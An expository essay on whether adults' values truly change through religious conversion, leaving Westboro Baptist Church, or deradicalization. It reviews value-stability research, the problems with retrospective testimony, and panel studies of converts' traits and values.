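# How deeply adults change values through conversion, cult exit and deradicalization

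## What it means for an adult's values to change

Adult value change is a lasting shift in what an adult considers worth pursuing or avoiding. Psychologists mostly study it by surveying the same people again after some years. Sociologists of religion and researchers on terrorism study more dramatic cases, in which adults convert to a new faith, leave a group that controlled their daily lives, or abandon a violent movement. People who go through such a break often describe themselves as transformed, but someone can change what they do, what they profess, what they care about or how they tell their own history without changing the rest.

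Megan Phelps-Roper left the Westboro Baptist Church in Topeka, Kansas, in November 2012, when she was 26. Her grandfather founded the church, whose members picketed soldiers' funerals to announce that God hates gay people and punishes America for tolerating them. She had carried its signs since she was five. According to The New Yorker's *Conversion via Twitter* (2015), her doubts grew out of friendships with people she argued with online. One of them, the Jewish blogger David Abitbol, asked about a sign calling for the death of gay people. Westboro excused her mother for having had a child outside marriage because she had repented, and Abitbol pointed out that the dead get no chance to repent. Phelps-Roper raised this with her mother, was not satisfied with the answer, and quietly stopped holding that sign, though she continued to hold the others.

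By the autumn of 2012 she no longer believed any of the doctrine but was still picketing. When a journalism student asked whether she ever tired of it, she truthfully said no, and explained in her journal, "If I believed it, I could do it forever." After she left, she still had emotional reactions that fit the beliefs she had dropped. On a drive to South Dakota, she was so afraid of God's wrath that she kept picturing her car careering off the highway. Outside a cabaret in Montreal, she felt a surge of disgust at the sight of drag queens, but she went in and watched the show.

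### Traits, goals and life story

Phelps-Roper's private beliefs changed over the summer and autumn of 2012, her behavior changed that November, and she made her public statement in February 2013. Changes in her values, identity and traits are harder to date or even to tell apart. Personality psychology has a useful scheme for distinguishing them.

In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?* (1995), the American psychologist Dan McAdams proposed describing people at three levels. The first consists of traits, which are broad and fairly stable patterns of feeling and acting, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. McAdams calls knowledge of traits a "psychology of the stranger" because they are what one notices about a talkative guest at a dinner party. The second level, which he first called personal concerns and later characteristic adaptations, includes a person's goals, life tasks,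 ways of coping, and values, all tied to a time, a place or a role. The third level is identity, which McAdams sees as an inner life story that joins past, present and expected future into a purposeful whole.

Saroglou (2015), in *Personality and Religion*, uses this division to predict that religion will have little effect on basic traits, because they depend heavily on genes and temperament. A change of religion should alter values, social attitudes and identity, because these emerge later in life and respond more to culture.

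Phelps-Roper's life story changed. She grew up thinking herself lucky to belong to the one church that preached God's word, and she now describes much of her work as making amends for what she did there. Her traits seem much the same, though nobody tested them. She argued tirelessly in public for Westboro, and after leaving she argued in public against it. She also kept some old habits. In Fresh Air's *How Twitter Helped Change The Mind Of A Westboro Baptist Church Member* (2019), seven years after Phelps-Roper left, the interviewer Terry Gross remarked that she answered every question with a quotation from scripture.

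It is harder to tell whether her values changed. Westboro's members taught her that loving your neighbor means rebuking him when he sins, because silence would let him go to hell. If she took that seriously, she may have cared about other people's welfare all along and changed only her mind about what would help them. Her beliefs would then have changed a great deal while that value stayed the same. Other details suggest that the value itself changed. As a high-school student she greeted the news of the September 11 attacks with "Awesome!", and ten years later she burst into tears at her desk over photographs of a famine in Somalia, while her mother wrote a blog post thanking God for it. Both readings fit her story, and no one measured her values before or after.

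### Schwartz's values and their normal stability

Most researchers who measure values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) summarizes. Schwartz arranges ten basic values in a circle. Self-direction and stimulation (together, openness to change) lie opposite conformity, tradition and security (conservation). Power and achievement (self-enhancement) lie opposite universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). Benevolence is care for the people close to one, and universalism extends that care to everyone. Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. Neighboring values tend to go together and opposite values compete, so a person who comes to prize one value more will usually prize its opposite less. According to this model, someone who leaves a strict church should move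 away from tradition and conformity toward self-direction. One might also expect Phelps-Roper to have moved from benevolence to universalism, since Westboro's families were devoted to one another and pitiless toward outsiders.

To judge how much conversion, cult exit or deradicalization changes people's values, we need to know how much ordinary adults' values change anyway. Researchers usually measure this by rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's scores on a value at one date and their scores on it later. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 means that the first ranking does not help predict the second. Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Across nine values, the correlation averaged 0.53 between neighboring survey waves, which were one to three years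 apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

Those correlations look low for something psychologists regard as stable, but much of the early drop is probably noise in people's answers. The correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after one year and fell only another 0.09 over the next eleven, whereas real change would build up more gradually. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* also cites retest correlations of only about 0.65 for Schwartz's values in earlier studies. Other samples give higher figures. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues tested 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals and found average correlations of 0.69 and then 0.77. A fair baseline over two to four years is between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the questionnaire and the sample.

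Age also affects how much values change. Over the twelve years of Dutch data, the average correlation was 0.47 among baby boomers and 0.34 among millennials, who came to value security and self-direction more and power and stimulation less. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before it. If a convert of 25 cares more about security at 35, age alone may explain the change.

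The most informative recent baseline comes from Australia, where Lake, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 2,875 adults in 2017 and again in 2019 (*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, 2024). Values correlated at 0.55 on average across the two years. Narrow traits such as sociability or anxiety, which 2,424 of the participants also reported, correlated at 0.75. These averages agree with Saroglou's ordering, in which traits lie deeper than values. But Lake and colleagues also estimated stability separately for people who considered a value more or less important. At the 80th percentile of importance, the average for values rose to 0.77, about the same as the 0.74 for traits. For tradition, the value closest to religious observance, the estimate was 0.90 at the 80th percentile and 0.37 at the 20th.

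Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on the values they prize, and that doing so strengthens those values further. They expect such values to resist deliberate attempts at change, though they did not test this. Fewer than half of the original participants returned for the second of the three waves, and those who stayed were older and cared more about rules and security. If the pattern holds, claims about conversion need stronger evidence, because a committed member of a movement presumably ranks its central values near the top, and ordinary adults hardly ever change the values they rank there. A real reversal of those values would be rare, unlike a shift in values the person never cared much about.

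### Disengagement and deradicalization

Terrorism researchers also distinguish changes in conduct from changes in conviction, either of which can happen without the other. Popp, Canna and Day (2020), in *Common Characteristics of “Successful” Deradicalization Programs of the Past*, a review for the US military's Joint Staff, define disengagement as a change of role that usually reduces a person's part in violence, and deradicalization as a shift in attitude away from supporting violence for political or ideological ends.

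Northern Ireland is an example of disengagement alone. Under the 1998 peace agreement, members of the IRA and of the loyalist paramilitary groups could leave prison early if their organizations kept to a ceasefire. The terms did not require a republican to stop wanting a united Ireland or to concede that the armed campaign had been wrong. A prisoner who went home, kept the peace and still thought the bombings were justified had disengaged without deradicalizing. Popp and colleagues classify the early-release program as generally successful.

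Phelps-Roper's last months at Westboro come close to the reverse, though the church's members waved signs and did not practice violence. She had given up the church's ideas but kept up the conduct, and someone watching the picket line that October would have taken her for a believer. She stayed because leaving meant losing her parents and most of her ten siblings, and she spent months trying to persuade her sister Grace to come with her.

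Popp and colleagues reviewed 30 official programs, of which nine aimed at deradicalization, five at disengagement and sixteen at both. They conclude that nearly all were disengagement programs in practice, because even where the goal was to change minds, success was judged by behavior (reoffending, membership or the level of violence). They describe assessing a person's thoughts and values as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". A low rate of reoffending is good for public safety, but it doesn't show that participants changed their minds.

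### Overwriting and suppression

A sincere change of mind does not settle what has happened to the old disposition. Phelps-Roper had rejected Westboro's teaching and was not hiding a secret loyalty to it, but she still felt disgust outside the cabaret. An old disposition may be overwritten, meaning that new learning has removed it, or suppressed, meaning that it is still there but something keeps it from showing, whether effort, new habits, new company or just a lack of occasions. Suppression requires no pretense, and the person may not know it is happening.

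Developers of language models face the same question, because they train a model first on a vast body of text (pretraining) and then on a much smaller set of examples meant to change its behavior (fine-tuning). If fine-tuning only suppresses what the model acquired in pretraining, an unusual prompt or a little more training could bring it back.

Since nobody can inspect a person's dispositions directly, the evidence has to come from circumstances in which a suppressed disposition would reappear and an overwritten one would not. Four signs follow from the definitions:

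1. The old reaction returns when an old cue appears. The drag queens in Montreal were such a cue. Some cues take years to arrive: Phelps-Roper told the interviewer Samantha McMurdock, when her daughter was 14 months old, that the Westboro beliefs which still surfaced most often concerned parenting. She rejected them, but she had never seen another way of raising a child.

2. The old outlook returns when social support for the new one falls away. In that case the new friends, spouse or program were holding the old disposition down. The sign is ambiguous if the person has meanwhile gone back to old companions, who may be teaching the outlook afresh. Phelps-Roper's life has not put this to the test, since she left with her sister, found hosts who welcomed her, and later married one of the people who had argued with her online.

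3. The person relearns the old outlook unusually fast. The comparison has to be with a newcomer: if a recruit needs two years to become a zealot and a lapsed member needs two weeks, something survived the lapse. It need not have been a value. Someone who still knows the scripture, the slogans and the people can resume the part quickly without having wanted it in the meantime.

4. The old reaction leaks out under stress or haste. Holding back a habitual response takes attention, and a frightened, tired or hurried person has less to spare. Phelps-Roper's terror on the road to South Dakota came when, by her account, she and her sister were crying all the time.

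The signs can also fade. Phelps-Roper told McMurdock that she had to "overwrite" beliefs that had become instinctive, which she did by deliberately spending time with gay people, Jews and others she used to picket. She said she had not had hostile thoughts about them in a long time. That is the best evidence for overwriting that one person's testimony can give, but it covers only the situations she has been in. A sign's appearance is stronger evidence of suppression than its absence is of overwriting, because the right cue may never have come up. She seems aware of this, and told Fresh Air that without a new model to replace the old one, "it's easy to go back to just what you know."

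A return to earlier commitments can also be a choice. The editor's introduction to a guest column by Phelps-Roper, *Come read with me*, says she feels that her religious upbringing never left her and is trying in some ways to return to it. Nothing there suggests a relapse into Westboro's hatreds. She told Fresh Air that there was "so much good" in how her parents raised her and that she wanted to separate it from the rest. Deliberately returning to part of an old life after years of examining it differs from the reaction of the woman who flinched outside the cabaret, even if both would appear on a questionnaire as old values coming back.

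## How to tell whether an adult's values really changed

To find out whether someone's values have changed, researchers can give the person a questionnaire before and after. They can also record a life history, question friends and relatives, time the person's reactions to words, track conduct or, in prisons, consult professional risk assessments. Most evidence about converts and leavers comes from life histories, because hardly anyone was studying them before they converted or left. Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion* that outside observers rarely record a conversion as it happens.

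### Why testimony exaggerates change

Only an interview could have revealed the private doubts Phelps-Roper had in the months when she was still picketing. But people who tell their life story already know how it turned out, and they select and slant the earlier events to fit that outcome.

The sociologist David Snow spent a year and a half among American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement centered on chanting. In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), Snow and Machalek call what he heard "biographical reconstruction". One couple said they had thought they were happily married until chanting revealed the illusions between them. A 29-year-old man said that after thirteen months of practice he could see the true state of his earlier life, since even a person who seems completely happy may have problems he is unaware of. An interviewer who had met them before they converted would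 presumably have recorded all three as contented. Snow also found that many members exaggerated or invented parts of their stories. He and Machalek don't regard this as lying, because the converts were bringing their past into line with what they now believed.

The sociologist James Beckford made a similar argument in 1978 about Jehovah's Witnesses, whose accounts of conversion follow the movement's teaching. According to McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, Witnesses describe a slow, measured recognition of the truth in which their organization is the protagonist, while converts to other groups describe a flash of insight. McKinnon adds that any story needs a problem to resolve, so converts have to find one in the years before they converted. Someone who later leaves the group will retell the story with a different ending, so a former member's account of the group needs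 as much caution as a convert's account of life outside it.

How much people report changing can depend heavily on how they remember their former selves. *Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998) compared 40 Christian students who reported a conversion experience in the previous two years with 40 who had become more religious without one and 50 whose religion had not changed. All of them rated their present and remembered past sense of self, which included confidence and self-esteem but not values. The converts reported an improvement of 14.6 points and the unchanged group 3.9. The converts rated their present selves only 2.6 points higher than the unchanged group did, but rated their past selves 8.1 points lower. About three quarters of the converts' extra improvement therefore came from how poorly they rated their former selves. They also remembered feeling more stressed than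 the unchanged students did, but not significantly more stressful events.

The converts may really have been at a low point. The comparison was also uneven, because the unchanged students recalled themselves six months earlier, while the converts recalled themselves six months before a change that could itself be two years old. Zinnbauer and Pargament defend remembered scores by arguing that people's standards for rating themselves can shift. A convert who rated himself averagely spiritual before his conversion may later decide that he was not spiritual at all then. If he rates himself average again after converting, comparing the two ratings will miss a real change. A careful study would collect a rating before the change and later ask participants to rate their earlier selves from memory as well.

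Memory can also understate change. Hayward, Maselko and Meador (2012), in *Recollections of Childhood Religious Identity and Behavior*, used surveys that asked the same people the same questions about ten years apart. According to Patheos' *Recollections of childhood religion* (2012), 25% changed their answer about whether they had been religious as children, but only 10% changed their answer about whether they had gone to church regularly. Remembered identities shifted toward people's adult ones, which made their lives look more continuous than they had been. Most of these adults had no conversion story, but some converts prefer continuity too. McKinnon mentions Muslims who speak of reverting to Islam and neo-pagans who say they were always that way. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of story a person's group values. Evangelical converts, cult leavers and reformed extremists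 mostly tell stories of contrast, so they are more likely to exaggerate change, and it is safer to ask them about their past behavior than their past identity.

Telling the same story every time is not strong evidence that the story is accurate, either. *Stability of childhood maltreatment self-reports*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, found a correlation of 0.79 between people's accounts on different occasions. But *Measuring childhood maltreatment to predict early-adult psychopathology* compared what 18-year-olds said with what informants had reported during their childhood. Agreement reached at most 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two methods identified largely different people. The informants may have missed a good deal, but one of the two sources was often wrong, however consistent the later accounts were. So Phelps-Roper's journal from 2012 is better evidence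 than her later interviews on the same point, because she wrote it before she knew how things would turn out.

Converts who describe their past as worse than it was usually believe what they say, but prisoners have reasons to say things they don't believe, because officials who think them reformed may grant them privileges or an earlier release. Psychologists call this impression management. Religious groups exert similar but milder pressure. Snow and Machalek cite an observation from the 1950s that groups push newcomers to display a conversion, often in emotionally charged settings, and that many avowed converts then show little lasting change in behavior. The eighteenth-century evangelist George Whitefield saw this in his own converts, whom he called "a rope of sand" toward the end of his life. He had preached and moved on, while John Wesley had organized his converts into societies.

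Prisoners may have less reason to fake a change in values if their interviewer has no say over their release. They may still sincerely misremember their earlier values, and only records from that time can correct this.

### Who is available to ask

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether conversion lasts depending on where they recruit. If half of a church's converts leave within three years, a researcher who recruits at the church will conclude that conversion lasts, while one who recruits at a support group for former members will conclude that it doesn't. People who changed quietly, or who left and went back, are hard to find in either place.

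In *Cavorting with the Devil*, Holden found many autobiographies by former Jehovah's Witnesses describing years of turmoil, but almost no research on members who leave voluntarily. Someone who drifted away without much distress has little reason to write a memoir. Zinnbauer and Pargament included only students who said they were religious, so their sample left out anyone who had converted eighteen months earlier and since lapsed. They picked ten students to interview, partly because teaching assistants considered those students verbally skilled.

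Surveys that follow people over time lose participants. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) used data from a German study in which 2,405 people took part in the first wave, but only 623 completed all three waves over four years. If people in the middle of an upheaval are the most likely to drop out, such a study will underestimate change.

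### Repeated questionnaires and the reliable change index

A questionnaire completed before the change does not depend on memory, but its scores contain a lot of noise. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyzes old data from a values questionnaire and finds that nearly all the movement in scores within a year was measurement error. After correction for that error, the estimated one-year correlations ranged from 0.96 for social values to 0.99 for religious values. Over ten years they fell to 0.68 and 0.90, so a one-year follow-up would miss most of the change.

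To judge whether one person has changed by more than the noise, psychologists use the reliable change index:

(later score − earlier score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability))

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Reliability is the share of the variance (SD squared) that reflects real differences between people. SD × √(1 − reliability) gives the typical error in a single score, and multiplying by √2 accounts for the error in both scores. For someone who has not changed, the index will fall between −1.96 and +1.96 in 95% of cases.

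If a scale has an SD of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.7, a typical value (Oeltjen and Kandler report 0.70 to 0.84 for their trait scales), the typical error is √0.3, or 0.55 points, in one score and 0.77 in the difference between two scores. Multiplying 0.77 by 1.96 gives 1.52, so a person's score has to change by about 1.5 points to exceed measurement error at the 95% level. If the reliability is instead 0.65, the retest correlation that earlier studies found for Schwartz's values, the threshold rises to 1.64.

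The change required to count as reliable is large for a six-point scale. A devout person who starts at 4.8 on tradition can rise by only 1.2 points, which is too little to count as a reliable increase, though the scale could still show a decrease. Researchers who test all ten of Schwartz's values also risk false positives. If the errors are independent, someone who has not changed has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold on at least one value, so researchers should name in advance the value they expect to change.

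A study can show that converts changed on average without showing which of them did. Zinnbauer and Pargament's scale had a retest reliability of 0.79, and the remembered scores had an SD of about 12, so a student's score had to change by about 15.3 points to exceed the change expected from measurement error alone. The average convert's score changed by 14.6 points, just under that threshold. The group's average change was still far beyond chance, because errors largely cancel out across 40 people. A change below the threshold doesn't prove that a person stayed the same.

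### Informants, implicit tests and conduct

Friends and relatives may notice what a person conceals or cannot see. Oeltjen and Kandler looked for changes in traits after events such as a new job, a breakup or an illness. Each participant could name up to three informants, most of whom knew the participant very well. With very few exceptions, effects appeared in either the participants' own answers or the informants' answers, but not in both. Earlier work could not have revealed this, since all 89 samples in a meta-analysis they cite relied on self-reports alone.

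Other evidence gives more support to self-reports. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that, among 1,630 older adults, self-reports and informant reports agreed strongly over three waves. Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020), in *Personality change*, also found some support for people's later accounts of how they had changed, so these accounts have some value as evidence.

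All these studies concern traits. Values are probably harder for others to see, because the same act can serve different values. Westboro's members, for example, picketed out of what they considered love of neighbor. Informants also take sides. Phelps-Roper's parents knew her best before she left and her new friends know her best now, but neither group is neutral about her leaving.

Psychologists use implicit tests to get around deliberate answers. Typically, a person sorts words as fast as possible by pressing keys, and psychologists take faster sorting when two ideas share a key as a sign that the person associates them. Such a test might detect an old reaction that someone sincerely disowns. Küchler (2025), *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development*, describes an experiment with 231 adults in which people compared themselves with their past selves or with others.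 Their stated views of their own traits changed, but the implicit measures did not.

The implicit measure may have shown no change because what people say about themselves changes more easily than their underlying values, or because the measure was too noisy. Such tests often have retest correlations of only about 0.5, so one person's score would have to move nearly two standard deviations before the change could be distinguished from noise. A quick association may also reflect familiarity rather than values. After years of picketing, Phelps-Roper would probably link certain words quickly whatever she values now.

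Conduct is harder to fake for years than testimony, and reconviction records do not depend on what the offender says. But these records miss undetected offenses, and an offender can keep a clean record without changing their beliefs, as happened in Northern Ireland.

Prison and probation services combine several kinds of evidence in structured risk assessments. For violent extremists, these include the VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, second version, revised) and the ERG 22+ (Extremism Risk Guidance), which the prison and probation service of England and Wales developed. In both, a trained assessor works through a fixed list of factors and then forms an overall judgment instead of adding up a score. The ERG 22+ has 22 factors grouped under engagement, intent and capability, and the plus sign means that assessors can also consider anything else that seems relevant. The VERA-2R covers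 beliefs, social context, history and capacity, motivation, and protective factors.

These tools help officials judge danger and plan supervision, so a prisoner's rating may fall merely because his network has collapsed. Assessors can check what he tells them against files and staff observations, but a cooperative manner can still mislead them, as Usman Khan's did before he killed two people in London in 2019.

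### The most convincing design

A convincing study would measure people's values before any of them changed, which would take a large sample because few people convert in a given period. Zinnbauer and Pargament handed out 695 screening questionnaires to find 52 eligible converts, plus ten students who had both had a conversion experience and changed denomination. At that rate, a researcher who wanted a hundred students like those ten would have to test about 7,000 and then wait two years.

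The study would also need a comparison group matched on age, starting values and, ideally, some other upheaval such as a move or a marriage. Otherwise it may attribute to conversion a change that any new start would have produced. In Zinnbauer and Pargament's study, students who had become more religious without a conversion reported an improvement of 14.2 points, almost the same as the converts' 14.6. The same informants should describe each person before and after, and the study should follow people for years, including those who leave or go back.

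Finally, researchers would have to see how people react when they again encounter cues tied to their old values. They can't ethically expose a former bomber to propaganda as a test, but they can stay in touch and see how people respond to events that happen anyway, such as a family funeral, the birth of a child or a chance meeting with old comrades.

Existing research has parts of this design. In long-running Dutch and New Zealand panel studies, researchers questioned some converts before they converted and can compare them with people who did not convert, but the data are self-reported. Research on released terrorism prisoners often records years of conduct but little about values. Interviewers can ask former extremists about old cues, but usually only after they have left the movement. The full design is hardly feasible for violent movements because researchers cannot survey enough recruits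 before they join. The nearest substitute is to measure prisoners' values when they enter a program and have people with no power over them repeat the measurement several years after release.

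## Religious conversion: traits, goals and identity before and after

Psychologists who ask how much conversion changes a person usually start from *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, a review by Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999). The review concluded that conversion has minimal effects on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience), but can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes and behavior, which belong to the second level of personality in McAdams's model, and their identity and sense of what life means, which belong to the third. The pattern seemed to hold for sudden and gradual conversions, for people who sought out a religion and people who felt seized by one, and for old religions and new movements.

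Paloutzian and colleagues had weaker evidence than their conclusion required, and they acknowledged that most of the research was retrospective and cross-sectional. Researchers had asked converts what they used to be like, or compared them with other people at a single date. No one had kept up a systematic program of research.

In a later Slovak study, *Personality change following religious conversion*, Halama and Lačná (2011) asked 60 self-described converts to rate their personalities as they remembered them from before conversion and as they were at the time of the study. Close acquaintances rated the converts in the same way. Hui, Cheung and colleagues report in *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* that the ratings improved on emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, self-esteem and meaningfulness. But the acquaintances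 were also relying on memory, and many had presumably heard the convert's own version of events, so the improvement doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that traits hardly change.

### Two panels that began before conversion

Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, used eleven waves of a nationally representative survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults. They studied institutional conversion to Christianity and deconversion from it, meaning changes in people's affiliation rather than experiences they reported. They found 181 converts and 450 deconverts.

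The converts went to services more often and prayed more as they approached conversion, but their belief in God did not grow. Their emotional stability, extraversion and agreeableness fell slightly around the time they converted, which Bleidorn and colleagues had not expected. Leavers lost belief and gave up religious practice before, during and after leaving, and became a little less agreeable, conscientious and open when they left. Neither group's well-being changed. Bleidorn and colleagues conclude that the psychological changes were generally small and occurred mostly in religious belief and practice.

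The Slovak converts remembered improving on the same three traits that fell among Dutch converts. The two studies differ in country and in whom they counted as a convert, so the Dutch result doesn't prove the Slovaks wrong, but it is what one would expect if converts remember their former selves as worse than they were. Recollections and repeated surveys also differ on self-esteem. In Zinnbauer and Pargament's study, American students recalled a steep rise in self-esteem. Entringer, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *No Evidence for Transactional Effects Between Religiosity and Self-Esteem*, used repeated surveys from a secular country and found no evidence that self-esteem and religiosity, measured by belief in God, churchgoing and prayer, affected each other.

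The other large panel comes from New Zealand. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) analyzed nine years of its data. Patheos gives the sample as 31,604 people, which is presumably the whole survey rather than the number who changed religion, since only about 630 of the 20,000 Dutch adults did so. Stronge and colleagues measured the Big Five and Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers modesty and a lack of greed. Converts' traits did not change before they converted, but afterwards they scored higher on Honesty-Humility, conscientiousness and neuroticism. People who gave up religion had already risen in Honesty-Humility and fallen in agreeableness before they left.

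Patheos says these results partly confirm the old idea that finding religion changes a person's character, and adds that the change lasts at least nine years. The results don't support that duration, because the whole study lasted nine years and researchers could track someone who converted in the seventh year for only two more. Patheos also concedes that the size of the change is still an open question. In a large survey, a shift can be statistically reliable but too small for a convert's friends to notice.

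The two panels' results partly match. Neuroticism is the opposite of emotional stability, so converts in both countries changed in the same direction, becoming somewhat more prone to worry and low mood. Leavers in both countries became less agreeable. But conscientiousness rose only among the New Zealand converts, and extraversion and agreeableness fell only among the Dutch ones. The changes appeared at the time of conversion in the Dutch panel and after it in the New Zealand panel. With so many traits tested, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Patheos suggests that converting in a largely secular country may isolate people and so make them anxious, but Stronge and colleagues did not investigate this.

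The rise in Honesty-Humility would matter most for values, because becoming more modest and less greedy is close to caring less about power and achievement. However, people who were about to leave religion changed in the same direction, so the content of a new faith is unlikely to explain the rise.

Paloutzian and colleagues' claim that conversion changes traits little has held up fairly well. Even the changes that both panels found are small, and they contradict the converts' own accounts of improvement. Both panels concentrated on traits, so they provide much less evidence about whether conversion can transform goals and identity.

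### Schwartz's values before and after

Hui and colleagues tested part of that claim in a survey of Chinese adults, most of them in their twenties, recruited through churches, universities and Facebook advertisements in Hong Kong and Macau. Of 455 people who were not Christians at the start, 46 called themselves Christians about three years later. All but two of these converts had previously had no religion. Hui and colleagues compared them with 92 people who had stayed non-Christian and 92 who had been Christians throughout, both groups matched to the converts on sex, age, education and income. Everyone completed Schwartz's values survey at the beginning and the end.

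Four of the converts' values changed differently from other people's, but their Big Five traits did not. The converts came to care more about tradition and benevolence, and less about achievement and conformity. They started out close to the nonbelievers on tradition and benevolence and ended up closer to the Christians. The result for power was also significant, but mainly because the nonbelievers came to value it more.

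These changes were modest. Group membership explained 5.7% of the variation in how much people changed on tradition, and about 4% for each of the other values. If values were as stable in this sample as in Lake and colleagues' Australian one, the converts' rise in benevolence was about 0.4 standard deviations. That is noticeable in a group but far too small to detect in any one person.

Under the usual correction for testing ten values at once, a result needs a p-value of 0.005 or less instead of 0.05, and only the increase in tradition meets that threshold. It is also the least informative of the four results. In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues define tradition as respect for and acceptance of the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion, so a sincere convert's score should rise almost by definition. Answers to the tradition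 questions were also only weakly related to one another, with an internal consistency of 0.35 where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The increase in benevolence would be a better sign of a change of character, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Converts came to value conformity less, although Christians in general value it more than nonbelievers do. Hui and colleagues speculate that becoming a Christian in a very secular society takes some willingness to defy others' expectations, and that conformity would rise again once the converts had settled among fellow Christians. If so, some of the change the survey recorded came from the act of converting rather than the religion, and would be temporary.

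Anxiety and stress also fell more among the converts than in the other groups. This fits converts' stories of finding peace better than the Dutch and New Zealand findings do. But the converts began the study more anxious than the nonbelievers, and people at an anxious point in their lives tend to become calmer whether or not they convert.

Values might keep changing long after conversion. Chan and colleagues, working with the same survey project, found that 1,242 Protestants and 2,006 nonbelievers differed on all ten values, most widely on tradition, with a gap of 1.14 points on a nine-point scale. They then followed 695 of these people for three years. Among people with the same score in 2009, the Christians scored 0.34 points higher on tradition in 2012 than the nonbelievers, and lower on hedonism, self-direction and security. The researchers take this as a sign that religion alters these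 values.

The same figures could appear even if neither group had changed on average. A Christian with an unusually low tradition score in 2009 will probably score nearer the Christian average the next time, partly because the first score contained some error, while a nonbeliever with the same score will probably move toward the nonbelievers' average. If a one-point difference between two people in 2009 predicts a 0.7-point difference in 2012, a constant gap of 1.14 points between the groups produces an apparent effect of religion of 1.14 × 0.3, or 0.34. Hui and colleagues' long-standing Christians valued tradition slightly less after three years than before. So there is no good evidence here that believers' values keep moving in the direction of their religion.

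No one checked whether the converts' new values lasted, either. Hui and colleagues measured those values once, at most three years after conversion. Chan and colleagues mention research in which people valued security more right after a terrorist attack, but its importance to them had returned to normal five months later. A follow-up of the 46 converts could have shown whether their benevolence also returned to its earlier level.

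### Dramatic and nominal conversions

One objection to the panels is that they study the wrong people. Someone who ticks "Christian" for the first time may have married into a church, moved to a town where most people attend one, or started going for their children's sake. If most converts in a panel are like this, the average will show little change even if a few people changed a great deal.

Zinnbauer and Pargament define religious conversion as a radical change in the self, in response to turmoil or lasting stress, through which the self becomes identified with the sacred. Conversion in this sense and a change of church can each happen without the other. They criticize a 1972 study that found conversion to be a slow and undramatic process, on the grounds that its subjects were simply new members of the Mormon church.

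The Dutch results give the objection some support. Converts' belief in God did not grow as they approached conversion, as it should have if they were unbelievers who had found God. Perhaps many joined for social reasons, or had believed for years and only now acted on it. *Religious conversion and self transformation* (Stout and Dein, 2013) reports interviews with eleven people at an Anglican church in London who called themselves born again. Most described committing themselves to Christian beliefs that had long been in the background, and one man in his forties said that his faith had "always been dormant". They also said they were now centered on God instead of themselves and had handed over control of their lives. These are changes in goals and identity of the sort Paloutzian and colleagues describe, in people whose basic beliefs had not changed very much.

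Averaging across converts could hide large changes in a few of them. Suppose that one in ten of the 181 Dutch converts changed by one standard deviation on some trait and the others did not change. The average change would be 0.1 standard deviations. If the trait scores correlate at 0.7 over time, a simple before-and-after comparison of 181 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.16 standard deviations, so it would probably miss one of 0.1. The panels can therefore rule out a large change in the typical convert, but not in a small minority.

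Hui and colleagues looked for such a minority by counting how many people had changed by at least half a standard deviation on a trait or on a general belief about the social world. They found no more of them among the converts than among the nonconverts. Measurement error alone often moves a score that far, so it could have hidden a few real transformations. They did not report the same count for values.

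Researchers could avoid dilution by recruiting only people who report an intense conversion. Zinnbauer and Pargament did this, and their results count somewhat against the idea that a dramatic conversion marks a deeper change. The converts and the students who had become more religious without converting reported nearly the same improvement in their sense of self. They also differed little on a scale of closeness to God and spiritual experience, where the converts gained 5.2 points and the others 4.5. The only significant difference was in how far they felt their lives had been transformed, which the converts rated at 48.2 out of 56 and the others at 45.0.

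The two groups were hard to tell apart in interviews. One convert said that a friend had patiently explained Christianity to her until she accepted it, and that she already had many of what people call Christian characteristics. A student in the other group said that his change "really just happened suddenly" when a religious friend from his track team died. Zinnbauer and Pargament suggest that the groups may have reached the same outcome at different speeds, or had similar experiences but labeled them differently. They also acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed subtler differences. Since all the students described their former selves from memory, the near-equality between the groups may only mean that both had learned to tell the same kind of story.

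Sudden and gradual conversions were also hard to tell apart in Stout and Dein's interviews. The few people who could name the moment they were born again had all been searching beforehand. One woman dated her conversion to about February 2002 but called it the culmination of several months of searching, "if not a year or two". Another fell to the floor laughing when a visiting preacher approached her but still described her conversion as gradual. Stout and Dein think radical, dramatic conversions are probably the least common type, and cite the explanation that they remain the stereotype because they are so vivid.

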